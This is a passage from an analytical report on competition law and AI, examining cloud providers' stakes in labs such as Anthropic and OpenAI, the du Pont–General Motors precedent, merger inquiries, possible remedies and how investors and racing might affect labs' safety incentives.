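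The provider also has to keep refusing to sell to the rival. Levy and colleagues assume that it makes this decision publicly and cannot reverse it. Otherwise it would be tempted to sell to the rival for the extra profit. A cloud provider can normally rent its chips to someone new when a contract ends, so a vague policy of favouring a partner may not last. A contract that promises the partner all of a data centre's capacity for years is a much firmer commitment.

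Jing worries most about Nvidia, which sells scarce chips to labs and also invests in several of them. But if Nvidia owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, refusing to sell chips to one of OpenAI's competitors would increase the value of Nvidia's stake enough to cover its loss only if OpenAI gained at least about 29 times that loss. Jing also argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favour the labs it has invested in. This would be true only if favouring them raised Nvidia's total profit, after counting losses on its stakes in any other labs it harmed.

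Jing's worry about non-profit developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, is stronger in one respect. Nvidia owns no shares in them, and they buy so few chips that losing their orders would barely affect its sales. But they also take little business from OpenAI, so Nvidia would gain little by turning them away. Jing knows of no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured anyone to protect its investments.

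A stake can also discourage a cloud provider from cutting off a rival lab's compute (foreclosure), even though it might make the provider compete less hard on price. Google owns all of Gemini, so it would keep all of Gemini's gain if it cut off Anthropic. If doing so cost Google $100 million in compute profit, earned Gemini $150 million and cost Anthropic $400 million, Google would be $50 million better off without any Anthropic shares. With 13.4% of Anthropic, it would lose another $54 million, leaving it about $4 million worse off and giving it a small reason to keep supplying Anthropic.

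Suppliers and distributors in other industries have favoured companies they own. Levy and colleagues cite several studies which found that American cable systems tended to favour television networks they owned and leave out those they did not. But a study of the Chicago Northwestern railroad suggests that investors did not expect similar favouritism there. The railroad's share price rose on news that Union Pacific was more likely to gain effective control of it through a partial stake. The price should have fallen if investors had expected Union Pacific to make the railroad turn away business from competing lines.

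Smaller cloud companies could also lose out. Jing argues that Amazon and Microsoft in effect tied their investments to spending on their own clouds, an arrangement that companies such as CoreWeave had too little capital to match. OpenAI threatened antitrust action over its spending requirements. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover $276 billion of business that other clouds can no longer win. But these commitments make up less than a third of Anthropic's total obligations, and SpaceXAI, Akamai and Nscale have won some of the rest.

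### Whether the keiretsu shut outsiders out

While American trade negotiators were pressing Japan over the keiretsu, Lawrence's *Efficient or Exclusionist* (1991) found that imports had a smaller share of the Japanese market in industries where keiretsu companies had a larger share of sales. Head, Ries and Spencer (2002) report in *Vertical Networks and U.S. Auto Parts Exports* that this was true of both horizontal and vertical groups. They also cite a study by Fung, who found that the United States exported less to Japan in industries where the groups were strong.

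Gary Saxonhouse objected that Japan's supplies of land, labour, capital and raw materials could explain its unusual trade. In *Economic Growth and Trade Relations* (Saxonhouse, 1993), he also argued that this trade had been distinctive for too long to blame on any one institution. The postwar keiretsu cannot have caused a pattern that began before they existed. Saxonhouse added that if the groups did reduce imports, they may have done so because their members were efficient rather than because they colluded.

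In 1995, Weinstein and Yafeh examined whether keiretsu companies colluded and concluded that, if anything, they competed more aggressively than other companies. This could explain both their low profits and the lack of imports, since foreign companies have little reason to enter a market where prices barely cover costs. In a later review of the research, *An International Perspective of Japan's Corporate Groups and Their Prospects*, Yafeh found limited evidence about the groups' economic roles and little sign that they had recently had a major effect on Japan.

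Head and colleagues modeled why a carmaker in a vertical group might prefer its own suppliers. Suppose an outside supplier sells a part for $100. A supplier inside the group spends $110 to make it but can design it to fit the car better, which saves $15 in assembly. The carmaker and the inside supplier together gain $5 a part. If they split this equally, the supplier earns $2.50 a part and must sell at least 400,000 parts to recover $1 million of design work. A carmaker that needs fewer parts would buy from the outside supplier.

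A test of the model used data on American exports of 53 kinds of car part to 26 countries between 1989 and 1994. As the model predicts, countries with large-scale car production imported fewer American parts. Japan imported more American parts overall than its economic characteristics would suggest, but relatively fewer of the kinds for which vertical keiretsu were prominent. Countries where American carmakers had factories imported more American parts, especially those that needed a lot of engineering. Supplier networks can therefore increase their members' trade while reducing that of outsiders.

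Japan's imports of car parts were high overall, which suggests that the keiretsu did not close the whole market. Either better design or favouritism could explain why carmakers bought less from outsiders for the parts where keiretsu were strong.

A lab's choice of cloud is also hard to interpret when the lab has adapted its software to a partner's chips. If another cloud charged 10% less for compute, but Claude ran 15% more cheaply on Amazon's own Trainium chips than on comparable ones, Anthropic would have a good reason to choose Amazon without any pressure from it. A clause that stopped Anthropic from using the cheaper cloud would be better evidence of exclusion than its choice of supplier.

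### What a provider can learn

A compute provider can see how much capacity a lab uses and when it trains its models. Jing thinks the provider may also learn about the models' design and the lab's research priorities. SpaceX could pass such information to xAI. Amazon supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic and could learn when each plans to expand.

Information about prices could raise or lower what customers pay. Suppose Google and Anthropic are bidding for a bank's business, and Google would normally offer $72 million to be fairly sure of winning. If Google knows from its marketplace that Anthropic usually charges similar customers $90 million, it can offer $88 million and still win the contract, and the bank pays $16 million more. If it learns instead that Anthropic usually charges $70 million, it may cut its offer to $69 million, in which case it still wins the contract but the bank saves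 money.

In the longer term, a lab may be less willing to develop something new if its supplier can copy it early. Jing adds that the mere possibility of slower service or higher prices could change how a dependent lab behaves. A contract can forbid a provider from sharing a lab's data with the provider's own model developers, but the lab would struggle to detect a breach because a competitor can also launch a similar product by coincidence.

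An AI lab that uses several clouds limits how much any one supplier can see about it, but reveals some information to more competitors. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which have their own AI models.

### Signs of competition and their limits

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the best models to tend towards a natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can, because training a model is expensive but serving another customer costs little. If training costs $10 billion, a lab with a billion customers needs $10 from each to recover the cost, while a lab with 100 million customers needs $100. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among less advanced models.

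So far, several companies have stayed at the frontier. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, but Anthropic and Google now compete with it closely. The economist Jason Furman has called the market "fiercely competitive", and *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) also describes fierce competition among the largest AI companies. According to research cited in the paper, companies in a young industry first compete hard to win the market, and many then leave. Today's strong competition could therefore be an early stage, before the industry becomes more concentrated.

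Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs have fallen too. Suppose a monopolist's customers would buy nothing at $20 and steadily more as the price falls. If each unit costs $10 to supply, the monopolist earns the most profit by charging $15. If the cost drops to $1, it earns the most by charging $10.50. The price falls by 30% even though the monopolist has no competitors. Strong competition would have pushed it much closer to $1.

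Profits would be a better test. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it does not seem to be charging monopoly prices. But a lab's profits can also be low because its suppliers charge too much, as Weinstein and Yafeh found with Japanese banks and their clients. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to compare what each lab pays for similar compute with what that compute costs to provide.

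Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put some limit on prices. In early 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said Chinese models, many of them open-weight, were only months behind the best American ones. A lab can still charge more for its newest model, but customers who are happy with last year's quality have cheaper options. Many customers who choose an open-weight model will still rent the compute to run it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

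The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud providers benefit from scarce compute because they control the supply, and from more efficient models because people use more AI when it gets cheaper, which brings the providers more business. This makes the providers powerful, but it also gives them a reason to supply as many labs as possible, since a provider that expects to profit from AI in general has less to gain from helping one lab beat another.

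The institute's point about distribution is harder to rebut. It expects that as models become cheaper and more alike, the advantage will move to companies that already have customers and software to put the models into. When the success of the Chinese lab DeepSeek alarmed investors in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but Anthropic's reliance on the providers' marketplaces for 44% of its revenue supports the same argument. A provider could keep selling a competitor's model but gradually move its own to the top of the list or charge the competitor a higher fee.

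Scarce compute also makes it harder for new labs to enter. Anthropic paid much more for short-term compute than for compute under long contracts, and a new lab would have trouble getting a long contract without a large investor. Anthropic and OpenAI can protect themselves by renting from several clouds, but a small lab may not have enough engineers to adapt its software to several kinds of chip.

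Using counts of deals, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti found that large listed American AI companies were active in about two of the industry's five layers on average in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four. These companies recently accounted for nearly 70% of the deals that AI companies made in firms that build models, and 15% of those in firms that supply computing power. The percentages exclude investors from outside the industry, such as pension funds, so the large companies did not necessarily supply 70% of the money.

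*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map ties among about 9,700 organisations. The map can help regulators find companies that many others depend on. But the search started from 36 large model developers, which may explain part of the concentration around them. The map also cannot include private deals or show whether a customer got a fair price.

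### Competitors that the partnerships paid for

The best argument for the partnerships is that they may have given customers more labs to choose from. A start-up that wants to compete with Google needs billions of dollars' worth of compute before it has much to sell. Amazon and Google had the money and the data centres, and each might profit from investing in a lab even if its own models lost. Without their investment, Anthropic might have stayed small or sold itself to one of them. If so, a somewhat weaker incentive to compete on price would harm customers much less than losing one of the leading labs.

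This argument is strongest for the early years, when few other investors could have offered both the money and the chips. By the eve of the IPO, Amazon and Google had supplied roughly $41 billion of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised, and the public then bought far more. A lab that can raise that much from other investors no longer needs a competitor to keep it in business.

The argument is also a stronger defense of the investment than of every condition attached to it. Microsoft might not have invested in OpenAI in 2019 without exclusive rights. But Amazon later invested $50 billion in OpenAI without becoming its only cloud provider, and Google has kept funding Anthropic while Anthropic spends heavily with Amazon. Providers now seem willing to invest without exclusivity, so a rule against exclusive terms would probably not have stopped these deals.

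Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave helped create a competitor to the large clouds. But the AI Now Institute found from CoreWeave's 2025 share offering that the company was deeply in debt and depended almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft for its sales. A competitor puts less pressure on its rivals' prices when those rivals are also its main customers.

Some labs that large companies funded did not remain competitors for long. Microsoft and Nvidia were investors in Inflection AI in 2023, according to Vipra and Korinek. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, to run its AI division.

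## When a minority stake counts as a merger

A merger authority usually has to show that a deal counts as a merger under its own law before it can examine whether the deal is harmful. Most inquiries into the AI partnerships ended at that first step, so their outcomes are weak evidence that the partnerships are harmless. American law works differently, and its leading case on minority stakes involves a supplier that bought shares in its customer, as Amazon and Google have done.

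### Degrees of influence

A passive investor hopes to profit from a company's shares and does not try to affect how its managers run it. Authorities mostly leave such investors alone. In the United States, for example, someone who buys up to 10% of a company's voting shares purely as an investment does not have to notify the government.

Material influence is the lowest degree of influence that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes it as the ability to affect another company's strategy and commercial aims without being able to decide them. An investor with more than 25% of the votes usually has it, because British company law lets such an investor block important resolutions. The CMA may also examine stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones.

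Votes are only one source of material influence. The CMA also looks at loans and supply contracts, and in AI cases at compute commitments and distribution agreements. It then asks whether these make the lab so dependent on its partner that the partner can sway the lab's decisions.

The European Commission can review a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control, which means "decisive influence". A minority investor can have decisive influence if it can veto the company's budget, business plan or senior appointments, or if so few other shareholders vote that it regularly wins. The nearest British equivalent is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy. Full legal control normally requires more than half of the votes.

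Ryanair's stake in its rival Aer Lingus shows how much the choice of test can matter. Ryanair built a stake of nearly 30% while trying to take over Aer Lingus. The European Commission blocked the takeover in 2007 but could not make Ryanair sell the shares it already owned, because they did not give it control. The British authorities found that the same shares gave Ryanair material influence, and in 2013 they ordered Ryanair to cut its stake to 5%.

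In Britain, an investor's move from one level of influence over a company to the next can count as a new merger, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *Open and shut lessons from the CMA’s Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*. An investor that already has material influence can therefore invest billions more without creating a new merger, as long as it does not gain de facto control.

### The Clayton Act

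Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a US law from 1914, sets no such levels. It prohibits a company from buying "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Buying a small stake in one company can therefore be illegal even when taking over another company completely would be legal. The section exempts stock bought "solely for investment", as long as the buyer does not use it "by voting or otherwise" to lessen competition.

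A separate law requires companies to report large deals to the government and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. A purchase of shares in a corporation counts only if the shares carry votes for directors. Amazon could therefore put billions of dollars into non-voting Anthropic shares without reporting the purchase. The government could still sue under section 7, but it would have to learn about the deal some other way and would have no waiting period in which to study it.

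Section 8 prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and for companies whose businesses overlap little. The government does not have to prove that the shared director caused harm. American officials also apply the rule when one company puts different people on two competitors' boards. Because the section mentions only directors and officers, it is unclear whether it covers an observer who attends board meetings without a vote. Section 8 has little bearing on Anthropic because neither Amazon nor Google appoints a director there.

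### Du Pont and General Motors

In 1949 the US government sued the chemical company du Pont over General Motors shares it had bought three decades earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1957) describes how du Pont acquired them.

Du Pont had been making explosives for more than a century by 1908, when the US Army and Navy decided to build their own powder plants. Du Pont began looking for other uses for nitrocellulose, its main raw material, and bought a maker of artificial leather. The First World War then brought it $232 million in profits and far more factory capacity than it would need in peacetime. By the end of 1917 it had also bought makers of celluloid, rubber-coated fabric, paint and varnish, all of which carmakers used.

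That December John Raskob, du Pont's treasurer, proposed spending $25 million on General Motors stock. He expected the car industry to be very profitable, but he also wrote that the stake would "undoubtedly secure for us" the carmaker's entire business in several of these products. Within about two years du Pont had spent $49 million and owned 23% of General Motors.

J. A. Haskell, du Pont's former sales manager, became a vice-president of General Motors and arranged to find out which suppliers it was using. The president of Flint Varnish, then General Motors' main paint supplier, expected to lose the business and asked General Motors to buy him out. Du Pont bought Flint instead and later dissolved it. By August 1921, four of General Motors' eight divisions bought all their paint from du Pont, and seven bought all their celluloid from it. Fisher Body, a car-body maker whose founders had kept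 control of its management, resisted buying from du Pont for many years.

Du Pont had also helped General Motors by borrowing $35 million in 1920 and 1921 to keep a large block of the carmaker's shares off the open market. A General Motors executive who had once worked for du Pont cited this help in a 1926 letter to a division manager. He thought du Pont deserved most of the division's business where it matched competitors on price, quality and service. This resembles the mix of rescue and favouritism in a keiretsu, although the executive also advised keeping a second supplier and putting the division's own interests first.

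After a trial of nearly seven months, the judge dismissed the government's case. He found that du Pont did not control General Motors and had not limited its freedom to buy from others. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his decision by four votes to two. The majority held that:

- Section 7 covers a supplier's purchase of shares in its customer, although the government had not used the section this way in 35 years.
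- The government can sue whenever a stake threatens competition, even decades after the purchase.
- It has to show a reasonable probability of harm, but not that the harm has happened or that anyone intended it.
- The investment exception did not protect du Pont, which had bought the shares partly to win a customer and had then used its influence to do so.

The ruling depended largely on how the justices defined the market. Du Pont's sales of finishes to General Motors were only 3.5% of all finishes sold to industry. But the majority counted only finishes and fabrics for cars, and General Motors bought about half of those. Since du Pont supplied 68% of General Motors' finishes in 1947, these sales alone made up roughly a third of the market for car finishes.

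The majority accepted that the executives had acted honourably and that du Pont had also won business on price and quality, but still concluded that the stake had helped du Pont reach its leading position. The 23% stake was especially powerful because the other shares were spread among more than 436,000 shareholders, 92% of whom held no more than 100 shares each.

The U.S. Supreme Court left the remedy to the lower court, which let du Pont keep its General Motors shares but transferred most of the votes to du Pont's own shareholders. The majority rejected this plan in *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1961). Du Pont's shareholders would still gain if General Motors favoured du Pont, and competitors might not try as hard to win General Motors' business. Du Pont could also sell the shares with their votes restored, and might use that power to get favours from General Motors.

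Du Pont then offered to give up the votes on all its shares. The majority objected that if du Pont gave them up permanently, someone else could gain working control of General Motors with a smaller stake. The majority ordered du Pont to dispose of all 63 million shares within ten years. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Orders Du Pont to Disburse GM Holdings* calls this the largest forced sale of its kind since 1911.

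### How far du Pont reaches shares without votes

Section 7 applies to stock with or without votes, so Amazon and Google cannot rely on their lack of votes alone. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 2005 in a case against Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative that supplied raw milk to two competing processors and had a half-stake in each. The cooperative had given up its votes in one of them after the government sued, but the court held that an acquisition could lessen competition even if it brought no control or influence. Amazon is in a similar position because it supplies compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic and owns part of each.

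The investment exception would probably not protect the cloud providers either. The FTC's staff found that the labs had to spend much of the invested money on the providers' services, which makes it hard to argue that the providers invested only for a financial return. But even without the exception, the government could prove a stake illegal only by showing that it was likely to harm competition.

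On that question, the evidence against Amazon and Google is weaker than it was against du Pont. Du Pont had its people in senior posts at General Motors and supplied two-thirds of the company's finishes. Amazon's minimum contract is about 12% of Anthropic's total purchase commitments and leases, and Google's is about 13%. General Motors had no other large shareholder to resist du Pont, whereas Anthropic's founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

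In 1961 the majority worried that du Pont could sell its shares with their votes restored. The same worry applies to Anthropic's Class N shares, which generally gain votes when an outsider buys them. Amazon could threaten to sell to somebody the founders dislike, but that buyer still could not outvote them. The 1961 decision dealt only with how to undo a proven violation, which is why the majority resolved doubts in the government's favour. It does not make non-voting stakes illegal in themselves.

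Microsoft's early partnership with OpenAI looks more like du Pont's with General Motors, because Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. Microsoft could argue that it won this business through a contract rather than its investment. A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI bought a large enough share of all AI compute for the exclusivity to hurt other providers.

### The inquiries outside the United States

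| Authority | Partnership | Decision | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Federal Cartel Office | Microsoft and OpenAI | November 2023 | No review | OpenAI did no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft first gained influence in 2019 |
| CMA | Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Not a merger | No material influence |
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | June 2024 | Not a merger | No lasting control |
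| CMA | Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | A merger, but approved | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No power to review | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| CMA | Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a merger | No material influence |
| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No new merger | Microsoft had material influence already and had not gained control |

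Of these seven decisions, only the one on Inflection reached a conclusion about harm to competition. Microsoft had not bought a controlling stake, but the CMA decided that hiring most of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology together amounted to taking over a business. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to review the same deal, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

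The decision on Amazon left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA could review a deal only if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the companies together had at least a quarter of some UK market. Anthropic was too small then, but its sales have since grown so much that size would probably no longer prevent a review. The CMA would still need a recent change to investigate, such as a new deal that gave Amazon material influence for the first time.

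### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to control of it.

The CMA concluded from the companies' internal documents that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did. Its support may have been essential to his return, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Microsoft was consulted about the new board only through Altman, and its views did not decide who joined.

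The documents also contained evidence of Microsoft's power over OpenAI's ordinary business. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But Microsoft seemed content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple, and OpenAI found new investors and launched products that competed with Microsoft's.

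During the inquiry, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's power over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that power. By then OpenAI was preparing a restructuring and had an interest in reducing Microsoft's influence, so its later account also calls for some caution. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019.

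That acknowledgement came too late to matter, because the CMA normally has four months to act after a merger takes place or becomes public. In 2019 it saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain and the industry was young. It looked again when Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023, but concluded that Microsoft's influence had probably not changed. By the time ChatGPT had made OpenAI important, the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment, which had given Microsoft its influence, had passed. Germany's authority ran into a similar problem. American officials would not face this deadline under the du Pont decision.

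In January 2025, during the CMA's review, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. The CMA cited OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft when it closed the case six weeks later, but added that its decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

The CMA's official case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), dates the inquiry's formal launch to 4 March 2025 and the decision to the next day. Critics suspected political pressure, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said the technology companies had persuaded the prime minister "to defang our competition regulator". The government had been urging regulators to promote economic growth, so the suspicion was understandable. But the one-day gap is poor evidence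 of political pressure, because the CMA had already been collecting documents for more than a year.

When Microsoft gave up its observer seat after about seven months, it said it no longer needed it because OpenAI's new board had made good progress. Microsoft probably lost little information by giving it up, since the CMA found that Microsoft executives were in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers. Microsoft also once had the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreements no longer included it.

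### The American response

After a judge ruled in its case that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, the US Justice Department proposed in November 2024 that Google be made to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and help its larger competitors. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Nobody had found the Anthropic stake illegal, and the department's decision to drop the demand does not amount to approval of it.

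The FTC voted 5–0 in January 2025 to let its staff publish their study of the AI partnerships, but two commissioners objected to the section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He opposed hasty regulation of AI but also wanted the agency to ensure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt competition from them.

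Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections but thought the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were shaping the AI market. She suggested that future work examine whether contracts between these companies could restrict what users can say.

Ferguson became the agency's chair that month, so his view mattered more than a dissent normally would. His statement leaves room for a case against a provider that controls a lab, but gives little support to one based on the staff's list of possible harms. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, also thought the study's many qualifications made it less useful as a basis for enforcement.

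Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who had ordered the study, made her remark about conflicts of interest to Axios in the week of Anthropic's IPO. Anthropic acknowledges such conflicts in its prospectus, but a conflict of interest is not an offence under section 7. A court would want evidence of its likely effect on customers or rival labs.

The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns possible harm to consumers, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded the testimony on 26 October. A finding that a lab misled its customers would not settle whether Amazon or Google may own part of it.

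Several other competition inquiries cover the wider cloud and AI markets, not whether a provider may keep its shares in a lab. In November 2024, news reports said the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft that included its cloud and AI businesses. In July 2025, a CMA panel recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. In November 2025, the European Commission began examining whether to apply its Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest platforms, to the same two companies' clouds. Japan's and South Korea's competition authorities have published general studies of generative AI.

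### Whether the companies designed the deals to avoid review

Several terms of the cloud providers' investments closely match gaps in merger law. Buying non-voting shares does not require an American merger filing. An American investor in a limited liability company generally has to report the deal only if it gets a right to at least half of the profits or assets. OpenAI's for-profit arm was such a company when Microsoft invested $10 billion in it, and Microsoft's share of the profits was 49%, according to news reports. Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported in March 2025, and 15% is the level at which the CMA may start to examine a voting stake.

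The limits on these stakes do not match the merger thresholds exactly. The CMA's 15% threshold refers to voting rights, so it would not explain a limit on non-voting shares. Amazon's 12% limit does not match any of the main legal thresholds. Anthropic's founders would probably have refused to give competitors votes even without merger law.

Microsoft also kept its exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's compute and use its technology, which gave it considerable influence. A company whose main aim was to avoid review would have been more careful about such terms, at least in Britain, where merger reviews take them into account. The companies probably avoided votes and board seats partly for legal reasons, and kept the commercial rights because those were worth more to them. Proving this would require internal documents, and the published versions of the British and American reports omit most of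 the relevant passages.

### Remedies

A cap would limit how much of a lab a provider can own. British authorities have used caps before. Besides cutting Ryanair's stake, they made the broadcaster BSkyB reduce its stake in its competitor ITV from 17.9% to below 7.5%. The objection is that a cap doesn't affect contracts. In the earlier example of Nova customers who switch to Claude, reducing Amazon's stake from 14.6% to 5% would cut what it recovers through its shares from $2.19 to $0.75 per lost customer, but it would still collect $4.50 in marketplace fees. A cap would also have to count convertible notes, or Amazon could keep a claim on far more of Anthropic's value than its shares represent.

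A firewall would stop a provider's cloud staff from passing a lab's information to the people who build the provider's own models. This would directly address one of the main concerns without undoing the investment. But the same senior executives oversee both businesses, and outsiders would struggle to detect a leak. In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court objected to relying on rules for du Pont's conduct for similar reasons. The majority thought that no order could list every form of improper influence in advance, and that enforcing one could take years.

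An access duty would require a provider to offer compute to competing labs on fair terms. Fair terms are hard to define when there are too few chips. If a provider has 100,000 new chips and three labs want 60,000 each, an equal split may leave all three unable to train the models they planned. Selling to the highest bidder favours the richest lab, and honouring the oldest contract usually favours the provider's partner. A regulator would have to choose among these rules and then check the prices, and providers might build less if they could not choose their customers.

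Divestiture, a forced sale of the stake, removes the financial interest completely and needs little supervision afterwards, which is why the U.S. Supreme Court preferred it. But Amazon and Google together own about 3.7 billion Anthropic shares, more than three times as many as Anthropic sold in its IPO, so a quick sale would probably push the price down sharply and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Spreading the sale over several years, as the justices allowed du Pont to do, would avoid most of this, but part of the conflict would remain until the last shares were sold. The compute contracts would also remain in force after the sale.

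Court cases are also slow. Twelve years passed between the government's suit against du Pont and the order to sell. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their main terms three times since the start of 2025, so a court could spend years on an arrangement the companies had already replaced. Requiring companies to report large non-voting stakes before they buy them would let officials examine them sooner. The European Commission proposed something similar for minority stakes in 2014 but dropped the idea after companies complained about the paperwork for harmless investments. A rule limited to investments of more than $1 billion in a supplier, customer or competitor would cover the main AI deals and require far fewer filings.

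## Effects on safety incentives

A cloud provider's stake in a lab could affect how long the lab tests a model before release and whether it holds back a dangerous one. No study has measured this effect. The debate relies on four arguments, a simple theoretical model of an AI race, and a few cases, mostly involving OpenAI.

### Pressure to release

The argument that investors push for speed has three premises. Investors earn more when a lab sells a better model sooner. They would bear only part of any harm the model does, because much of it would fall on people who own no shares. And they can influence when the lab releases its models. If all three are true, a lab with such investors will release models earlier than it would without them.

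The first premise is fairly well supported. The providers collect a fee on sales of Claude, and Google can delay some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether Anthropic would keep its authority to pause a release after missing those targets.

If holding back a new model for three months cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion at the latest quarter's rate. If the delay also made it miss a target, Google could put off paying up to $10 billion, bringing the cash shortfall to as much as $13.4 billion, about four times the lost sales. Anthropic could afford this, since it had $131 billion on hand before an IPO that raised about $93.5 billion. A pause of a year or more would be much harder, because it owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026,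 mostly for compute, whether or not it releases anything.

The third premise is weaker because Amazon and Google cannot vote on Anthropic's directors, and a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses most of the board. Public shareholders may also add some pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the demand for profits after the IPO will test the company's commitments. Critics told NPR much the same in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

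AI labs would feel pressure to hurry even if all their money came from pension funds, because customers can leave for a better model. The cloud providers' stakes are therefore responsible only for whatever pressure they add. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

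In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters. OpenAI had enormous compute commitments and owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, so a lab with such obligations can still delay a model. This was only a partial test, because OpenAI gave up just a month or two of sales before releasing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it had plenty of money after securing $122 billion from investors earlier in the year.

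### A shared owner and the race between labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

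The model's enmity term, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. There are n teams, and skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Suppose every team takes care s, and one of them considers cutting its care by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and each extra victory is worth s × e to it, the difference between winning and losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by d. The gain and the loss balance when

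s = μ / (n × e)

or at complete care (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a care level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half of the time. Five teams choose 0.2. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take complete care.

*Racing to the precipice* also found that the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much caution it must give up to get ahead.

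A shared owner might reduce enmity. If an investor owns 10% of lab A and 5% of lab B, a victory for B is worth half as much to it as a victory for A, so its enmity is 0.5. The argument's only other premises are that the labs are racing and that the owner can make them act on its preferences.

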